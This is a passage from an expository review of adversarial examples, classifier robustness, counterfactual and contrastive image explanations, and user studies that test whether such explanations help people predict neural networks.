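They also applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time. Images designed not to fool the other copies kept it only 4% of the time, and 86% returned to the correct label. This supports the distinction, since a pattern learned from the data should survive those variations. Crawford and colleagues add that there is probably no sharp boundary between the two types.

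All the copies share a design, so if that design makes every copy respond to the same meaningless signal, the signal will be scored as a real pattern. Fooling images suggest how much the design can matter. A second AlexNet with a different seed gave them the same label as the first in 64% of cases. Labels from AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a different design trained on the same photographs, matched in about 20%. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give a match 0.1% of the time, so even the lower figure suggests that both networks learned some of the same things from the data.

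A pattern can also help with prediction without being a property of the object. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, compares such patterns to lens flares, which can be useful for prediction although scientists usually treat them as a nuisance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the patterns are not useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

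Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) that small image changes designed to fool networks also affect people's judgements. Dujmović and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people saw altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds and their accuracy fell by less than 10%.

The evidence therefore supports both readings, for different images. To learn which applies to a particular counterexample, a researcher can test it on networks with other seeds and designs. Even if a network labels stripes "bus" because of a quirk, it still doesn't need the shape of a bus, so the refutation holds either way.

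### How robust are current networks?

Adversarial training has made image classifiers much harder to fool, but far from immune. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give figures for four robust ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 photographs. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255:

| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, under attack |
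|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Even for Swin-L, AutoAttack overturned more than a fifth of the correct answers. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a widely accepted combination of four methods. A stronger attack could only lower the figures, and they don't apply to larger changes or other kinds of change.

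*Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten robust networks with accuracies from 43% to 71% on CIFAR-10 under attacks that change the images by up to 8/255. The best dates from 2023, so newer networks may do better. Changing the training images without adversarial training helps much less against attacks of this size. Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to rebuild the training images. When Crawford and colleagues repeated that experiment, accuracy under attack was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

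Robust classifiers can still disagree with people about clear images. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust classifiers assigned to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes for these pictures. The classifiers matched people's choices about 50% of the time on average, but this is uninformative because exactly one of the two matches whenever they give opposite answers. In a fairer test, 17 robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures are counterexamples to the claim that robust classifiers separate classes in the same way people do. However, the researchers selected them for disagreement, so they don't show how often robust classifiers and people disagree about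 ordinary photographs.

Vision-language models are harder to sum up in one figure because they answer in sentences. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacks four small open models by altering 1,000 images and asking for a one-sentence description of each. A judge then decides whether the description fits a different image that the attacker chose or, in another version, whether its meaning has changed from the original description. The success rate depends on how strictly the judge compares sentences, so it can't be compared with a classifier's accuracy. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests vision-language models on naturally difficult images, in classification, outlining objects and answering questions. It concludes that the parts that process images need protection that adapts better and works across more conditions.

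## Changing an image until the answer changes

An adversarial change can make a network label a bus "ostrich" without helping people understand why, so researchers who want a change that people can interpret must set further conditions. *Question-Conditioned Counterfactual Image Generation for VQA* (2019), which concerns networks that answer questions about photographs, requires the new image to change the network's answer, differ as little as possible from the original, and look realistic. If the network says that a bus is yellow, the new image might show the same bus in white.

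As a formula, the search looks for an image x′ that minimises

loss(x′, Q) + λ · distance(x, x′) + γ · unrealism(x′)

where the loss is small when the network assigns x′ to the foil Q, and λ and γ set the price of changing the image and of making it look unnatural. Someone has to define "distance" and "unrealism", and the explanation depends on both definitions.

### What counts as a small change

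Suppose a network sees two features, a and b, and answers P when the score 3a + b − 4 is positive and Q when it is negative. At a = 2 and b = 1 the score is 3, so the answer is P. Lowering the score to 0 brings the input to the boundary between the classes, and the best way to do so depends on what we want to keep small:

| What to keep small | Change in a | Change in b | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
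| Straight-line distance | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.95 |
| Number of features changed | −1 | 0 | 1 feature |
| Largest change to any feature | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

The smallest change in straight-line distance lowers each feature in proportion to its weight, a by 3 · 3/10 and b by 3 · 1/10, where 10 is the sum of the squared weights. Someone who sees this change will conclude that both features mattered, while the second row changes only a. Changing b alone would also work, but b would have to fall by 3. The third row shifts both features equally, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues altered pixels to fool networks. All three changes are correct for the same network.

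Straight-line distance also depends on the units. If we record a in units ten times smaller, it starts at 20 and its weight becomes 0.3. The shortest change then lowers a by 0.8 of the new units and b by 2.8, so b looks like the main reason, although the network is the same as before. Pixels share one scale, but several methods measure distance using the numbers inside a network or an image generator, and those have no natural unit.

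Another weakness of straight-line distance on pixels is that faint changes to the whole image add up to very little distance. Repainting a bus white might change 10,000 pixel values by 0.5 each, a distance of √(10,000 · 0.5²) = 50. An adversarial change of 0.0065 to each of 150,528 values has a distance of about 2.5. Without the realism term, the formula is essentially the one Szegedy and colleagues used to make adversarial examples, so the search finds static, because a white bus is about 20 times as far from the original image.

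### Retrieving a real photograph

The surest way to get a realistic image is to look for an existing photograph. Goyal and colleagues trained a model to do this with their balanced question-answering data, for which paid workers had picked, out of 24 similar photographs, one that gave the same question a different answer. Asked about the colour of a fire hydrant, such a model could answer "red", add "unlike this", and show a hydrant of another colour. It works as follows:

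1. A shared part turns the question and each photograph into vectors and multiplies them number by number.
2. One output uses the result for the original photograph to predict the answer.
3. A second output compares the answer with the results for the 24 similar photographs and gives each of them a score.
4. The model shows the photographs with the highest scores.

To train the second output, Goyal and colleagues added a penalty for each photograph that the workers had not picked:

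max(0, M − [S(picked) − S(other)])

With a margin M of 1 and a score of 2 for the picked photograph, another photograph with a score of 1.4 adds 0.4 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.5 adds nothing. A simpler method would choose the photograph for which the network gives the original answer the lowest probability. If the question is "What is the woman doing?", that photograph may well have no woman in it.

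Grand and colleagues (2018), in *On the Flip Side*, trained a different model for the same task. It received information from a separate question-answering network, which they could replace with an untrained copy. Both teams counted how often the workers' choice was among the top five of the 24:

| Ranking of the photographs | Goyal and colleagues | Grand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.8% | 20.9% |
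| Lowest probability of the original answer | 21.7% | 22.1% |
| Most similar to the original photograph | 42.8% | 44.5% |
| Trained model | 43.4% | 54.9% |
| Trained model with an untrained question-answering network | – | 52.5% |

The first trained model barely beat a ranking by similarity, which ignores the question. The second did better, but it lost only 2.4 points when the question-answering network was untrained, so its choices depended little on what that network had learned. The trained network was weak, with an accuracy of 47.7%, and a better one might have contributed more. The workers' choice is also only one of several good answers, so a method that picks another photograph is not necessarily wrong.

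A more basic problem for explanation is that the model of Goyal and colleagues learns which photographs people pick, but its training doesn't require it to give the retrieved photograph a different answer. A researcher could ask the model the same question about each candidate and discard those that get the same answer as the original photograph.

The most similar photograph is not always the most informative one either. In 2008 the cognitive scientists Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman proposed a model of how teachers choose examples, which Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, set out in full. The learner has several hypotheses h and updates them on an example d by Bayes' theorem:

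P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / [sum of P(d | h′) · P(h′) over all hypotheses h′]

The teacher knows the right hypothesis and chooses the example that raises the learner's belief in it most. The best examples therefore rule out alternatives. Suppose a user considers three hypotheses equally likely: the network reads the hydrant's colour, it always answers "red" to questions about hydrants, or it answers "red" when anything in the photograph is red. If the first is true, these examples have very different effects:

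| Photograph and answer | Hypotheses left | Belief in the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Red hydrant, "red" | All three | 1/3 |
| Yellow hydrant on a grey street, "yellow" | Reads the colour, or looks for anything red | 1/2 |
| Yellow hydrant beside a red car, "yellow" | Reads the colour | 1 |

A system that ranks photographs by similarity isn't designed to favor the one with the red car. Users may also read too much into what it shows them. *Sampling assumptions* describes a game in which people guess the borders of a hidden rectangle from a few examples. They drew tighter borders when they thought a knowledgeable teacher had chosen the examples.

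### Swapping regions between two photographs

A retrieved photograph usually differs from the original in many ways, and the user has to work out which of them changed the answer. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, copy only a few regions from the second photograph into the first. They split a classifier into its convolutional layers, which turn a photograph x into a grid of cells F(x), and the remaining layers, which turn the grid into class scores. For a photograph x of class P and a photograph y of class Q, the edited grid is

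(1 − m) ⊙ F(x) + m ⊙ R·F(y)

where m is 1 for the cells to replace and 0 for the others, and R rearranges the cells of y so that any of them can go anywhere. The aim is to reach class Q with as few replacements as possible.

A 7-by-7 grid allows 49 × 49 = 2,401 single replacements, but about 2.8 million pairs. Goyal and colleagues therefore try each single replacement, keep the one that raises the log-probability of Q most, and repeat until the network gives Q a higher probability than P. Like the search for sets of segments to remove, this doesn't guarantee the smallest set.

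| Images | Grid | Average replacements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 × 4 | 2.67 |
| Sanskrit characters | 4 × 4 | 1.46 |
| Birds, random second species | 7 × 7 | 7.4 |
| Birds, similar second species | 7 × 7 | 5.3 |

For example, the first replacement in turning a 3 into a 5 puts a horizontal stroke where the 3 has its upper curve. In one photograph, the network had mistaken a red-winged blackbird for a bronzed cowbird, probably because the red patch on its wing was hard to see. The search copied a red patch from another blackbird into the photograph.

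When Goyal and colleagues used a different photograph of the same second species, the first replacement fell in the same cell of the original bird 78% of the time. When they changed the second species, the figure was 42%, as we should expect when the foil changes. But changing only the photograph still moved the first replacement to a different cell in about a fifth of cases.

The replaced cells nearly always lay on the bird, but only 20% of replacements matched the same body part in both photographs. In one failure, the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) draw on several photographs of the second species and require both regions to show the same body part. They report that their explanations match body parts 27% more consistently and that their search is about ten times as fast.

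Sensible replacements are easier to understand, but the stranger ones may have been informative. If putting legs where the head was really does push the network towards the other species, its answer depends little on where the parts of a bird are. A method that allows only sensible replacements cannot reveal this.

Region swaps resemble activation patching in language models, because they copy internal activity from one run into another. The composite photographs in the 2019 paper are only illustrations, made afterwards by pasting pixels. Each cell combines information from a wide area of the image, so pasting the highlighted pixels may not have the same effect as replacing the cell. Goyal and colleagues call their explanations faithful by design. That is true of the later layers, which respond to the edited grid as reported, but there may be no photograph that would produce such a grid.

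### What is present and what is missing

Some evidence for an answer consists of things that are absent. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever may have flu or pneumonia, and the lack of sputum and chills points to flu. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, give this example and apply the idea to networks. They look for two things in an image:

- The pertinent positive is a minimal part of the image that gets the same answer on its own.
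- The pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the answer, so its absence supports the answer.

For a white digit on a black background, adding means making pixels lighter. If δ is the addition to an image x of class P, the search for a pertinent negative minimises

c · max{z(P) − z(best other class), −κ} + β · Σ|δ| + Σδ² + γ · Σ[x + δ − AE(x + δ)]²

with all the logits taken from x + δ. The first term falls until another class leads P by κ, after which there is nothing more to gain. The next two terms keep the addition small. After each step, the algorithm moves every pixel's change towards zero by β and erases changes smaller than that. With β = 0.1, a change of 0.3 shrinks to 0.2 and one of 0.05 disappears, so most pixels stay exactly as they were.

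The last term measures realism. AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. After training on digits, it rebuilds digits well and other images badly, so a large error suggests that x + δ doesn't look like a digit.

For the pertinent positive, δ is the part of the image to keep, shown alone on black. The first term becomes max{z(best other class) − z(P), −κ}, where the logits z are computed from δ alone. The autoencoder term is also computed from δ alone.

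Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on a network that read handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. For a 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have made it a 5. For a 4, it was a line across the open top that would have made it a 9. A pertinent negative can only lighten pixels, whereas adversarial attacks can also darken them. This restriction makes the result easier to interpret, and the explanations looked reasonable even without the autoencoder.

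The autoencoder made the lines thicker and clearer, but it also added pixels that the network didn't need for its answer. Without it, the pertinent positive for one image of a 2 was a small part of the tail. With it, the pertinent positive had a thicker tail and more of the curve, but the network's confidence was the same. The shorter explanation therefore better shows how little the network requires, although the longer one looks more plausible to people.

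Colour photographs have no obvious equivalent of the black background. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as "no signal", which is another replacement value the researcher has to choose.

### Editing with an image generator

A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers u into an image. If it has learned to produce realistic faces, changing u slightly gives another realistic face. Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, in *CDeepEx*, use this to restrict the search:

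1. Find numbers u₀ for which the generator nearly reproduces the original image.
2. Record the remaining difference and add it back to every image the generator makes, so that the search starts exactly at the original.
3. Find the u closest to u₀ for which P and Q are equally likely and every other class is less likely.
4. Show the difference between the original and the new image.

The condition on the other classes in step 3 is important. An earlier method without it made the two chosen classes equally likely, but a third class often overtook both, as "sofa" could overtake two breeds of dog in the example above. The resulting edits mixed in features of the third class.

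The edit might reflect the generator rather than the classifier. To test this, Feghahati and colleagues used the same generator to answer "why not 8?" for four classifiers of digits. These had been trained on different numbers of eights and recognised 0%, 30%, 60% and 99% of eights. As accuracy rose, the edits came closer to a real 8. Since only the classifier changed, the differences between the edits must have come from it.

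They also planted a flaw by adding a small grey square to the top left corner of every 8 in the training data. The classifier then recognised only 5% of eights without the square and classified 77% of other digits as 8 when they had it. To explain why an image was not classified as 8, the method added a square in the corner, so it found a feature that the classifier was known to use.

A third experiment gives only weak evidence that a classifier had learned eye colour instead of hair colour. The classifier sorted faces into blonde women, dark-haired women and dark-haired men. When Feghahati and colleagues asked why a woman was not classified as blonde, the edit mostly changed her eyes, which led them to that conclusion. They then lightened the eyes by hand. The probability of "blonde" rose, as predicted, but in their plots it stayed below about 0.08 while that of "dark-haired" stayed above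 0.9, so the eyes were far from deciding the answer.

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, have since made more realistic edits possible. To make a counterfactual image, a researcher can add noise to a photograph and have the model remove it in many small steps, adjusting each step to raise the classifier's score for Q. Adding more noise allows larger edits but preserves less of the original.

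A diffusion model can easily change the whole photograph. If it gives a bird a new beak, slightly different feathers and another background, viewers may attribute the new answer to whichever change they expected to matter. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) therefore allows changes only inside a chosen region, which the program can select automatically or the user can draw. Its generator is a Schrödinger bridge, a model related to diffusion models that can start from a damaged image instead of pure noise.

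If an edit confined to the beak changes the answer, something about the new beak caused the change. But this doesn't show that the original beak mattered to the original answer. Painting a lion into an empty sky may change the label to "lion" even if the classifier had ignored the sky.

### One decision, many possible edits

In the two-feature example, every point on the line 3a + b = 4 is on the boundary, and there are far more ways to move a photograph into another class. Any one edit is therefore only one of many that would change the network's answer. Feghahati and colleagues acknowledge that even when an edit makes sense to people, other edits might still expose a flaw.

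A single edit can refute a claim about the classifier, but to show that the classifier relies on a feature in general, a researcher needs to find that feature repeatedly, across images and starting points. For most digits, three random starts of the *CDeepEx* search gave similar edits. But all three used the same generator and distance measure, and changing either might have produced different edits.

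A generator may also make changes that the classifier ignores. If the blonde women in its training data often wore lipstick, it may add lipstick whenever it lightens the hair. We can find out by testing the changes separately, as in this invented case:

| Changes kept | Lead of "blonde" over "dark-haired" (logits) |
|---|---|
| None | −3 |
| Hair | −2 |
| Eyes | 1 |
| Lipstick | −3 |
| Hair and eyes | 2 |
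| All three | 2 |

Changing the eyes is enough to change the answer, while changing the hair has a small effect and changing the lipstick has none. A viewer who saw only the finished image would probably have named the hair as the cause.

Realistic edits can hide part of what the classifier does. Feghahati and colleagues use a generator to avoid adversarial noise, which they consider unhelpful for understanding what concept a classifier has learned. But the retraining experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn from faint patterns that people can't see. If the generator can't produce those patterns, every edit will suggest that the classifier uses hair, eyes and beaks, even when its answer depends heavily on the faint patterns.

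At the other extreme, a powerful generator can replace a dog with a perfect cat. The classifier will label the new image "cat", from which we learn that it recognises cats, but little about how it told this dog from a cat. A realistic image is therefore not evidence that the edit reflects the classifier's reasoning. A better test is to repeat the search with a different classifier, as in the experiment with the eights. If the edit hardly changes, most of it probably came from the generator.

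### Editing through the classifier's own filters

Tariq, Zia and Ghafoor (2025), in *Towards Counterfactual and Contrastive Explainability and Transparency of DCNN Image Classifiers*, change activity inside the classifier instead of using a generator. Their network, a version of VGG-16, recognises 200 bird species with 69.5% accuracy. Its last convolutional layer has 512 filters. The network averages each filter's map to get a list g of 512 numbers, and one more layer turns g into class scores.

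For each explanation, a small additional network looks at g and makes one of two changes:

- To explain why the answer is P, it produces a mask of zeros and ones, and multiplies g by it. The filters that remain should be few but still give P.
- To explain why the answer is not Q, it produces a list of amounts to add to g. The additions should be few and small but give Q.

These are pertinent positives and negatives for filters instead of pixels. Both additional networks learn by minimising

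classification loss + λ · (sum of the mask or the additions)

and the first also receives a reward for keeping filters that contribute strongly to P. Raising λ from 1 to 4 reduced the average number of filters kept for one species from about 22 to 11 on test images, but also made the classifier less confident.

Only one layer follows g, so each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in g. Raising filter k by 1 increases Q's lead over P by w(k, Q) − w(k, P). If there were only two classes, the smallest total addition would raise only the filter with the largest difference, just as it raises only a in the two-feature example. With 200 species, Q must also beat the other 198, which may require raising several filters. For one photograph, the additional network raised 13. Its training encourages small changes but does not guarantee that they are the smallest possible.

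Tariq and colleagues also collected the filters that their method kept across all the test photographs of a species and disabled them. Recall is the percentage of a species' photographs that the network labels correctly:

| Species | Filters disabled | Recall before | Recall after | Recall, random filters disabled | Overall accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 31 | 93.3 | 30.0 | 93.3 | 67.6 |
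| Bronzed cowbird | 43 | 73.3 | 3.3 | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| American redstart | 33 | 80.0 | 23.3 | 76.7 | 66.0 |
| Myrtle warbler | 37 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 40.0 | 67.7 |

The filters clearly matter for recognizing their species. Tariq and colleagues also describe the features as exclusive to that species, but the overall accuracy contradicts this. The blackbird's accuracy fell by 63 points, which would lower the average over 200 species by only about 0.3 points, but the average fell by 1.9. The other species must have lost an average of about 1.6 points, so the network used some of these filters for other species too.

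The additions are computed without a realism term, so they may produce combinations of activity that no photograph would. For a photograph of a red-winged blackbird, additions to the filters' activity raised the probability of "bronzed cowbird" to 99.9%. The three filters that were most active after the additions seemed to respond to a red eye, a bluish sheen on the wing and the black neck that both species have.

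To check this, Tariq and colleagues edited the photograph by hand. Changing the eye colour alone did not change the answer. With a bluish patch on the wing, the probability of "bronzed cowbird" was 53%, and with both changes it was 82%. This supports their reading of the filters, at least for one bird, although the edits to the photograph had a weaker effect than the additions.

In another photograph, the network labelled a red-winged blackbird "Myrtle warbler" with 92% confidence. The most active of the filters it needed for this answer responded to branches in the background. This bird's patch was orange, and the additions pointed to the missing red. When Tariq and colleagues made the patch red, the network gave the correct answer with 96% confidence. The branches may have contributed to the mistake, but they were still in the edited image, so they were not enough to cause it once the patch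 was red.

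## Whether contrasts help people predict a network

The hope in the DARPA review was that contrasts would give users explanations they could use. One way to test this is to show people explanations and then ask them to predict what the network will do with new inputs. Mueller and colleagues consider such prediction tasks a promising way to study how people picture an AI system, especially alongside interviews.

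Many studies instead measure how much people like or trust an explanation. These ratings can be misleading, because a map can look convincing without matching what the network computes. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report that people in their pilot studies judged a network fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A study that measures only approval therefore can't show whether an explanation helped people understand the network.

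### Predicting a classifier's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested attribution maps on 1,150 people they recruited online. The procedure was as follows:

1. Show a participant five images with the classifier's answer to each, either with or without attribution maps.
2. Show seven new images without answers or maps, and ask what the classifier will answer.
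3. Repeat both steps twice.
4. Divide the accuracy of the people who saw maps by the accuracy of those who saw only images and answers.

A result above 1 means the maps helped. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the classifier's answer, even when the classifier is wrong. The second step leaves out the maps because they could give the answer away. If a method coloured its maps red for one class and blue for the other, people could predict every answer without learning anything about the classifier.

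Each person saw only one kind of map. A control group saw maps of whatever stands out in an image, computed without the classifier, to account for the possibility that seeing any map makes people pay more attention.

There were three tasks. One classifier told huskies from wolves by relying on the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the two animal tasks, the classifier was wrong about half of the images, so knowing the animal didn't help people predict its answer. The table gives people's accuracy in the last of the three rounds, in per cent:

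| Maps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Control maps | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |

SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps from several noisy copies of an image, helped significantly with the huskies and the leaves over all three rounds. Occlusion and Grad-CAM helped significantly only with the huskies. None of the study's six methods helped with the foxes. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit from occlusion maps on the leaves.

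The 15-point gain from occlusion maps on the huskies is encouraging, but this was a favourable case because people only had to notice whether the maps highlighted the animal or the background, which a map shows directly. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail on the foxes because they show which regions matter but not what matters about them. A highlighted ear could matter because it is pointed or because it is narrow.

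In support of this explanation, Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike by an automatic measure. With only three tasks, some other difference between the tasks could account for this result. If the explanation is right, an edited photograph with a differently shaped ear could show what the map leaves out, but they did not test edited photographs.

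They also compared the maps' usefulness with their scores on the deletion test. Maps that did better were no more useful to people, and possibly less. Faithfulness tests, though still necessary, therefore can't replace experiments with people.

### Predicting the effect of an occlusion

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people to predict the result of a contrast. They chose photographs that strongly activated one unit of an image classifier (here, a whole feature map) and made two copies of each. They covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each copy, choosing the position that left the unit least active in one and most active in the other. People had to pick the copy with the higher activity.

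Before answering, four groups of participants saw nine reference images for the unit. One group saw synthetic images that the researchers had optimised to activate the unit, another saw real photographs that activated it strongly, a third saw a mixture of the two, and the fourth saw photographs blurred except for one important patch. A control group saw no reference images. Each group had 50 online participants.

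People were right 60% of the time without reference images and 66–67% of the time with them, and the four kinds of reference image helped about equally. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but people without reference images could do better by assuming that the unit responded to the main object. Always choosing the copy that hid less of this object was right about 63% of the time, so people with reference images were only about four percentage points more accurate than this simple rule.

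Performance varied between units and tended to be better when the two squares had very different effects. The squares were already placed where their effects differed most in each photograph, so predicting the effects of two randomly placed squares would probably be harder.

The experiment does not measure how well occlusion works as an explanation, because the reference images did not show how occlusion affected the unit. A test could show people several occlusions with their effects and then ask about a new photograph. It would also be better to ask about the network's answer rather than the unit, since a unit can be very active without affecting the answer much.

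### Edited images or plain examples

Sixt and colleagues asked whether counterfactual images help people more than ordinary examples do. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. The position of the legs mostly determined the class, and the animal's colour gave a further hint when the legs were ambiguous. The shape of the blocks was also related to the class, but the background and the animal's posture were not.

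Because a program drew the pictures, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and see how often the network's answer changed. They then asked people whether each attribute was relevant to the network. One group of 71 saw a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how strongly the network favoured one animal over the other. Another group of 62 saw rows of edited pictures in which a single animal gradually changed class.

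The edits came from the classifier itself, which was an invertible network. Such a network can calculate which image would produce a given pattern of internal activity, so it needs no separate generator. The last two columns give the percentage of people who judged each attribute correctly:

| Attribute | How often changing it changed the network's answer | Grid of examples | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
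| Leg position | 41.7% | 85.9 | 100.0 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 59.2 | 82.3 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 93.0 | 90.3 |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| Background | 2.6% | 95.8 | 79.0 |
| Average | – | 80.8 | 84.5 |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant. The edited pictures helped people notice the effect of colour, probably because they could see one animal's colour change with its class. In the grid, they had to spot a tendency among 50 animals that also differed in other ways.

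But the edits also changed the background slightly, by 0.045 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.662 for the legs. Of the 21 people who mentioned the background change, 12 concluded it was relevant. As with the lipstick in the earlier example, an edit can mislead people by including a change that has little to do with the answer.

Those 12 people were not entirely wrong, since changing the background altered the answer almost as often as changing the shape of the blocks did. Sixt and colleagues count only the shape as relevant because its effect had a consistent direction, while the background pushed the answer either way at random. A yes-or-no question can't distinguish these two kinds of effect.

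A third group of 59 people saw pictures with highlighted regions that represented concepts the network had learned. They were right 32% of the time, worse than guessing. They could not tell whether a highlighted animal mattered because of its colour, its shape or its legs.

Some people wrote that colour was irrelevant because they had seen both a blue Stretchy and a blue Peeky. These pictures show that colour alone does not determine the answer, but colour can still make one answer more likely. Most people who reasoned this way missed the effect of colour. Users may therefore need an explanation of what a counterexample refutes as well as the counterexample itself.

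The grid also lets people compare inputs that get different answers. So the study mainly shows that an elaborate contrast should be tested against a simple one that needs only the network's outputs. The study tested whether people could name the attributes that affected the network's answers. To predict those answers, people would also need to know how much each attribute matters and what happens when attributes conflict.

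### Maps that compare two classes

Two papers from 2023 tested maps designed to answer "why P rather than Q?", but neither asked people to predict a network's answers to new images after seeing the maps. In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, Xie, Li and colleagues group the classes that a network tends to confuse, such as cello and violin. Within a group, they subtract the map for the other classes from the map for each class. For one photograph of a cello, the resulting maps highlighted the bottom of the instrument's body for "cello" and the middle of the strings for "violin".

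To test the maps, they showed people an image, two class labels and the heat maps for those labels, and asked which map belonged to which label. The participants were 60 postgraduates on a machine-learning course and 60 first-year students without experience of training deep networks. The researchers divided each group among three methods and also asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 5:

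| Maps | Postgraduates correct | First-years correct | Confidence, postgraduates / first-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate map for each class | 45% | 40% | 1.6 / 1.4 |
| Earlier contrastive method | 57% | 51% | 2.6 / 2.8 |
| Two-stage contrastive method | 83% | 75% | 3.6 / 3.4 |

Guessing would match two maps to two labels correctly half the time, so the separate maps were useless for this task. The contrastive maps were clearly easier to tell apart, but people could match them using what they already know about the objects. If one map highlights a red cross, people would match it to "ambulance" rather than "police van", whether or not the network used the cross. Maps that fit people's expectations can therefore score well on the test even when the network relied on something else.

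In *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, Wang, Wang and colleagues ran several automatic tests of their maps, including deletion and insertion, but their study with people measured only how convincing the maps were. Their method alters a photograph slightly so that the network favours Q over P, then maps the differences in the network's internal activity. A hundred engineering students saw three kinds of map for ten images and rated how far each convinced them of the network's answer. The contrastive maps averaged 4.34 out of 5, Grad-CAM 4.02, and I-GOS, which optimises a mask, 2.93.

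The students also guessed which classes the network might choose, but only before seeing any maps. Asking them again afterwards, about new images, would have tested whether they could predict the network. We only know that the maps increased people's confidence, which is harmful when the network is wrong.

### Starting from the answer a person would give

None of these studies chose the foil according to what the user expected. Miller's account suggests that this choice should matter, since people usually ask why something happened when they expected something else. The most direct evidence comes from *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024). In its experiment, people chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person. A simulated AI system that gave advice was right 71.4%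 of the time, and people without help were right about 30% of the time.

To predict the foil, the researchers trained a simple model on the choices of other lay people. For each task, the system took its own choice and the most likely wrong human choice, and scored both on intensity, goals and preferences. It then explained only the differences. Suppose that a 62-year-old woman wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system suggests pilates, but most people would choose resistance training. With invented scores:

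| | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable intensity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Builds muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Improves flexibility | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fits her preferences | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The contrastive explanation would be that resistance training builds more muscle, but pilates does much more for flexibility. A one-sided explanation would also list exercise intensity and the user's preferences, which don't help her choose between the two. GPT-4 turned the differences into sentences.

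The analysis included 628 people. Each did five tasks alone, 14 with one kind of help (or none), and five more alone. The results for the last five tasks, adjusted for how well people did on the first five, were:

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% |
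| Contrast with the predicted foil | 47% |

The predicted foil did significantly better than the one-sided explanation. Its lead over the random foil was less certain (p = 0.09), so the study gives only weak evidence that a good foil helps more than a random one. Surprisingly, people's own answers did no better as foils than predicted answers. Perhaps people learn less from an explanation that arrives after they have made up their minds, but the difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance.

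The contrast did not help people notice when the system was wrong. They followed 58% of its wrong suggestions whether the explanation used the predicted foil or was one-sided. Some would have chosen those answers anyway, because the researchers used the most likely human mistake as the wrong suggestion. But the wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy on these tasks, from 29% for people without advice to 14% for people who received it.

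People's impressions were again a poor guide to how much they learned. How competent they felt did not correlate with their learning, and those who enjoyed the task more learned very slightly less.

This is the strongest of these studies on the choice of foil, but it measured how well people learned to choose exercises. Someone could become good at that and still be unable to predict the system's mistakes. Similarly, Goyal, Wu and colleagues used their region swaps to teach people to tell bird species apart, which doesn't show that those people could predict the network. Buçinca and colleagues also had a formula that gave them the differences between two choices. With a deep network, a researcher would first have to find those differences by experiment, and the explanation could be wrong.

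The idea could still carry over. A researcher could ask which label a user expects for a photograph, explain why the network gave its answer instead of that label, and test how well the user predicts the network's answers on new photographs. A useful comparison group would see explanations that contrast the network's answer with its second choice.

### From novices to researchers

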